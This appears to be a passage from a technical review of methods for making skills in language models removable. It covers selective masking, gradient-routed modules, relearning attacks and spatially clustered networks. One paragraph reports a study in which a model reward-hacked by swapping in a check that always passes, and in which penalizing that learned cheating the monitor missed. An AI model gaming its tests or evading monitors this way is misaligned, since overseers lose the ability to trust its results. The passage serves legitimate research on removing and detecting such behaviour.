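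Selective masking resisted relearning well. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after the unlearning method RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or selective masking. The last figure is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data. A small part of the removal was superficial. The masked model at first recovered faster than a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early to match the masked model's general performance, but the two loss curves then met.

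However, the reserved region never learned much biology. Before the deletion, the model's biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Deletion reduced this figure to 1%, so most of the shortfall existed before the deletion. That doesn't matter if the only goal is to remove the skill, but it rules out giving the intact model to vetted biologists. Looser masks and a larger region raised the figure before deletion to 70%, but left 12% afterwards.

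### Forget examples without labels

To study missing labels, Shilov and colleagues used their English and Spanish model, trained on children's stories. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, 144 million tokens of Spanish updated the whole network. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts leakage, and here it was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every example the filter misses.

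In this 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, which suggests that the method may work better in larger models.

These leakage figures are probably too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign far too low a probability to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing any more knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training one extra bias per token after the deletion, but not when they measured leakage.

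### Modules that switch on and off

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) so that one training run would produce both the full model and versions without particular skills. They add several small modules to each layer of hidden units, one for each skill they may want to remove. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the large core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the added modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. What happens next depends on the batch of training data:

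- On a batch for skill $i$, the core and module $i$ both run. Module $i$ always learns from the batch. The core and the other shared weights learn from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
- On a batch of general data, the core runs and learns. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

The second rule makes the core work about equally well with or without a module. When Roland and colleagues set $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0, the core did well alone but worse with a module on, because the modules had not been trained on general data. When they set it to 1, the core came to depend on the modules and did much worse without them. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 gave nearly equal results with and without a module.

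They report results as compute ratios. First they train a baseline, an ordinary network of similar size, on all the data, and fit a curve to its loss on each type of text after $s$ training steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}.$$

Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach any loss $\ell$. The compute ratio of another model is then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}.$$

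A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it matches the baseline halfway through training. The ratio can make small differences in loss look large. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $s_0$ were 0, a loss 2.6% above the baseline's would give a ratio of 0.77.

The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module. The table gives average compute ratios over five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. The last column shows the ratios after brief fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each removed topic.

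| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matches five separately filtered models but requires training only one. The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, because a model can predict most words in a story about aliens without knowing anything about aliens. The difference is easier to see in the generated text. Given a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, GRAM wrote about an alien when the module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

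Only MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, returned almost to the baseline on removed topics. DEMix has the lowest ratio on removed topics, but only because it learned everything poorly.

Setting $p_{\text{as}} = 1$ serves as a control, because the core then learns from every batch and nothing keeps the module's topic out of it. Deleting the module at this setting left a ratio of 0.89, which rose to 0.97 after relearning. At $p_{\text{as}} = 0$, the ratio was 0.69 after deletion and 0.78 after relearning. Most of the removal therefore comes from the routing rather than from having a separate module.

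### Dual-use knowledge

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text, code and papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code.

GRAM again performed similarly to filtering on general text, kept fields and removed fields. With its module on, virology had a ratio of about 0.98. Gradually turning a module down from full strength to zero weakened performance in its own field and left general performance flat. This is a big improvement on the 2024 virology experiment.

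The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning each model on 512 sequences from each removed field for up to 200 passes and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test allows an attacker plenty of training but little data, since the sample is only 1.3% of what the baseline was trained on in each field. A real attacker could collect more, for example by downloading virology papers.

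A simpler method did equally well here. It trains a model on general data only, freezes it, and then trains a small LoRA adapter for each field. Removing an adapter restores the frozen model, which was never trained on that field's data. Roland and colleagues also swapped the two module types, building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the LoRA method's adapters as ordinary hidden units. In both cases the results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the kind of module. This is further evidence that controlling which data update which weights matters more than the module's form.

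With all four modules on, GRAM's virology performance stayed the same, whereas LoRA got worse on every field when several adapters ran together. GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model, they let unlabelled batches update every part of it. GRAM removed much more than filtering, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers first had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary layer's width to 1.25%, so the method needs some tuning when labels are scarce.

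Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and the compute ratio on removed fields fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which helps with every field, while a larger one learns more that is specific to a field. They caution that the larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms.

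Resistance to relearning also rose with model size, but this is less impressive because the relearning sample stayed at half a million tokens, which is about a fifth of the virology data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

### Labels that miss a whole type of behavior

Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, but a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of example. They list such errors as an open question.

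Ward and colleagues tested a case like this in reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model had to return a formula that reached a target number, along with the code that checked the formula. It could cheat by substituting a check that always passes, or in two subtler ways. A monitor recognized only the first kind. The researchers used the attempts it flagged to update only a module that they later deleted, and used all other attempts to update both that module and a second one that they kept.

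Penalizing flagged attempts instead taught the model to cheat in one of the ways the monitor couldn't detect, which it did on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the module was deleted and almost never afterwards. When the model was trained without routing, it still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the same module was deleted.

The unflagged kinds of cheating never became common under routing, probably because the flagged kind already earned the full reward. So the experiment shows that routing doesn't push a model towards hidden misbehavior, but not that deletion would remove a hidden behavior the model had already learned.

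### The two routes side by side

There seems to be no study that compares spatial clusters and routed modules on the same task, so the table draws on separate experiments.

| | Spatial clusters | Routed modules |
|---|---|---|
| When labels are necessary | After training | Before training |
| Who sets the boundary | A person or algorithm, by examining the trained network | The developer, in advance |
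| Features that several skills need | Often in one shared unit, wherever the wiring is cheapest | Mostly in the core, which learns to work without the module |
| Skills nobody labelled | May form a visible cluster | Mostly in the core, with no marked location |
| Wrong or missing labels | Spoil the search, but the developer can search again | Affect the whole training run, though absorption limits the harm |
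| General performance | Success 0.8–12.5% lower in navigation | Compute ratio of about 0.94 or higher |
| Relearning tests | None | About as slow as filtering |
| Largest network | Three layers of 2,048 units on top of an image network | 5 billion parameters, or 32 billion in fine-tuning |

The figures for general performance measure different things. Soligo and colleagues' spatial navigation networks also ended up with 89–96.5% fewer parameters than ordinary ones, so they need less compute to run, an advantage that success rates don't capture. Training them took 17% longer, however.

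Routing helps most with shared features. Routed training regularly runs the network without the module, so anything the retained skills need has to develop outside it. BIMT's length penalty doesn't require the network to perform well with a cluster missing.

In the task with three outputs, the network computes $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$. Suppose each training example asks for one output, and a developer routes the third to a module. The core has to compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ for the first two outputs, so the module only needs to supply $x_3^2$. Deleting the module spares the other outputs, as does deleting the $x_3^2$ unit in the BIMT network. In both cases the network can still compute two of the third output's three terms. If the developer routes $x_1^2$ to the module instead, the core still learns that square for the other outputs, so relearning it after deletion is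 trivial.

Labels have been fairly easy to obtain in the routed experiments. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, such as a collection of virology papers, and Shilov and colleagues used a public classifier. Dangerous material scattered across the web is harder to label. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Using it as a filter discards over 8% of the training data. Routing would send the harmless flagged text to the module, and deleting the module would remove what the model learned from that text.

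### Finding a skill that nobody named

A developer who discovers a problem after training can look for its cluster in a spatially trained model, but in a routed model the skill is somewhere in the core. Soligo and colleagues make the same contrast, noting that gradient routing requires a user to choose both the parameters and the data.

They also used a length penalty to train an agent to play the video game Pong, and the resulting network was sparse enough to read. It had strong connections to the input for the opponent's position. From these connections they could see, without having labeled the habit, that the agent had learned to use the opponent as a guide. This worked because the opponent always follows the ball, but the agent would have played badly against an opponent with a different strategy.

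The Pong network had only one module, so there was no separate cluster to cut out. Soligo and colleagues responded to the discovery by removing the opponent's position from the inputs and retraining the agent. Other researchers had noticed the flaw before, which made it easier to recognize.

Someone has to test a cluster to learn what it does. Researchers could disable the navigation agents' modules and see what each one did because they already had a good idea of what to measure. To identify a skill nobody suspected, a developer could read the training examples that activate a cluster most strongly. This needs no labels, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

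Even then, the cluster may not match the skill, as happened with modular addition and in the 20-task networks. So finding a skill this way is easier than removing it.

Rare skills are a more basic problem. As explained earlier, a weight in a BIMT network stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the prediction loss at a rate above $\lambda d$. That loss is an average over all the training examples. If only a fraction $f$ of them involve a skill, a weight that helps with nothing else has to reduce the loss on those examples at a rate above

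$$\frac{\lambda d}{f}.$$

If a skill appears in 0.25% of the data, as virology did for GRAM, the heaviest penalty that Liu and colleagues used on the formula tasks gives a threshold of 0.4 for the shortest connection and 8.4 for the longest. A rare skill may therefore never get its own cluster. The network would either fail to learn it or build it mostly from features that common skills already use, which a developer can't delete. This weakens the main argument for the spatial route, because dangerous knowledge is usually a small part of the training data. GRAM has a milder version of this problem. Roland and colleagues dealt with it by showing the model the rare fields three or four times as often, which a developer can do only after naming those fields.

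### Choosing what to remove after training

Methods other than spatial layout can also postpone the choice of what to delete. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own removable set of units, so nobody had to decide in advance which articles were harmful.

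Each layer has 500 shared hidden units that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines a fixed, random-looking choice of 100 units from the pool, and only those pool units run when the model reads that article. Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference rather than blocking gradients. The shared units also receive updates from every other article, which disturb anything they learn about one article alone. The article's own units receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn its particular facts first, which leaves little training signal for the shared units to learn them.

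To remove an article, the model uses the units of the most similar other article instead of the removed article's own. This erased most facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also mention, much like retraining without it. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

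This method works well for facts from one source but is a poor fit for skills. Thousands of articles contribute to a model's knowledge of virology, and the shared units are meant to store what many articles have in common. Switching off the units specific to each virology article would therefore leave that common knowledge in place. A developer could treat all of virology as one source, but would have to group the documents by topic before training. This is easier than labelling harmful text, because the groups could cover every subject and the developer could choose later which ones to switch off.

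Permanent deletion also has more side effects than switching. Each unit in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. If the masks are effectively random, deleting one article's 100 units would remove at least one unit from about 70% of all other articles, though usually only one or two. The damage from deleting one article is probably slight, but it would add up over thousands of deletions.

### Combining the two routes

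No published study appears to combine a length penalty with gradient routing. The two are compatible in principle, since the penalty changes the loss and routing changes which weights an example may update.

A developer could route the skills they can name and apply a length penalty to the core, where other skills might then form clusters. Removal would still rely on routing, which has strong evidence behind it, and the spatial map would be used only for inspection. The penalty would have to exclude the modules, because it might otherwise suppress the rare skills they are supposed to learn. It would also have to work in a transformer with billions of parameters, and the largest transformer trained with BIMT so far has two layers.

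One could also use spatial training on a small network to find which skills form clusters, then label and route those skills in the large one. This avoids applying BIMT at scale. However, the small network may not learn the skills that make the large one dangerous, in which case this method would miss the skills that matter most.
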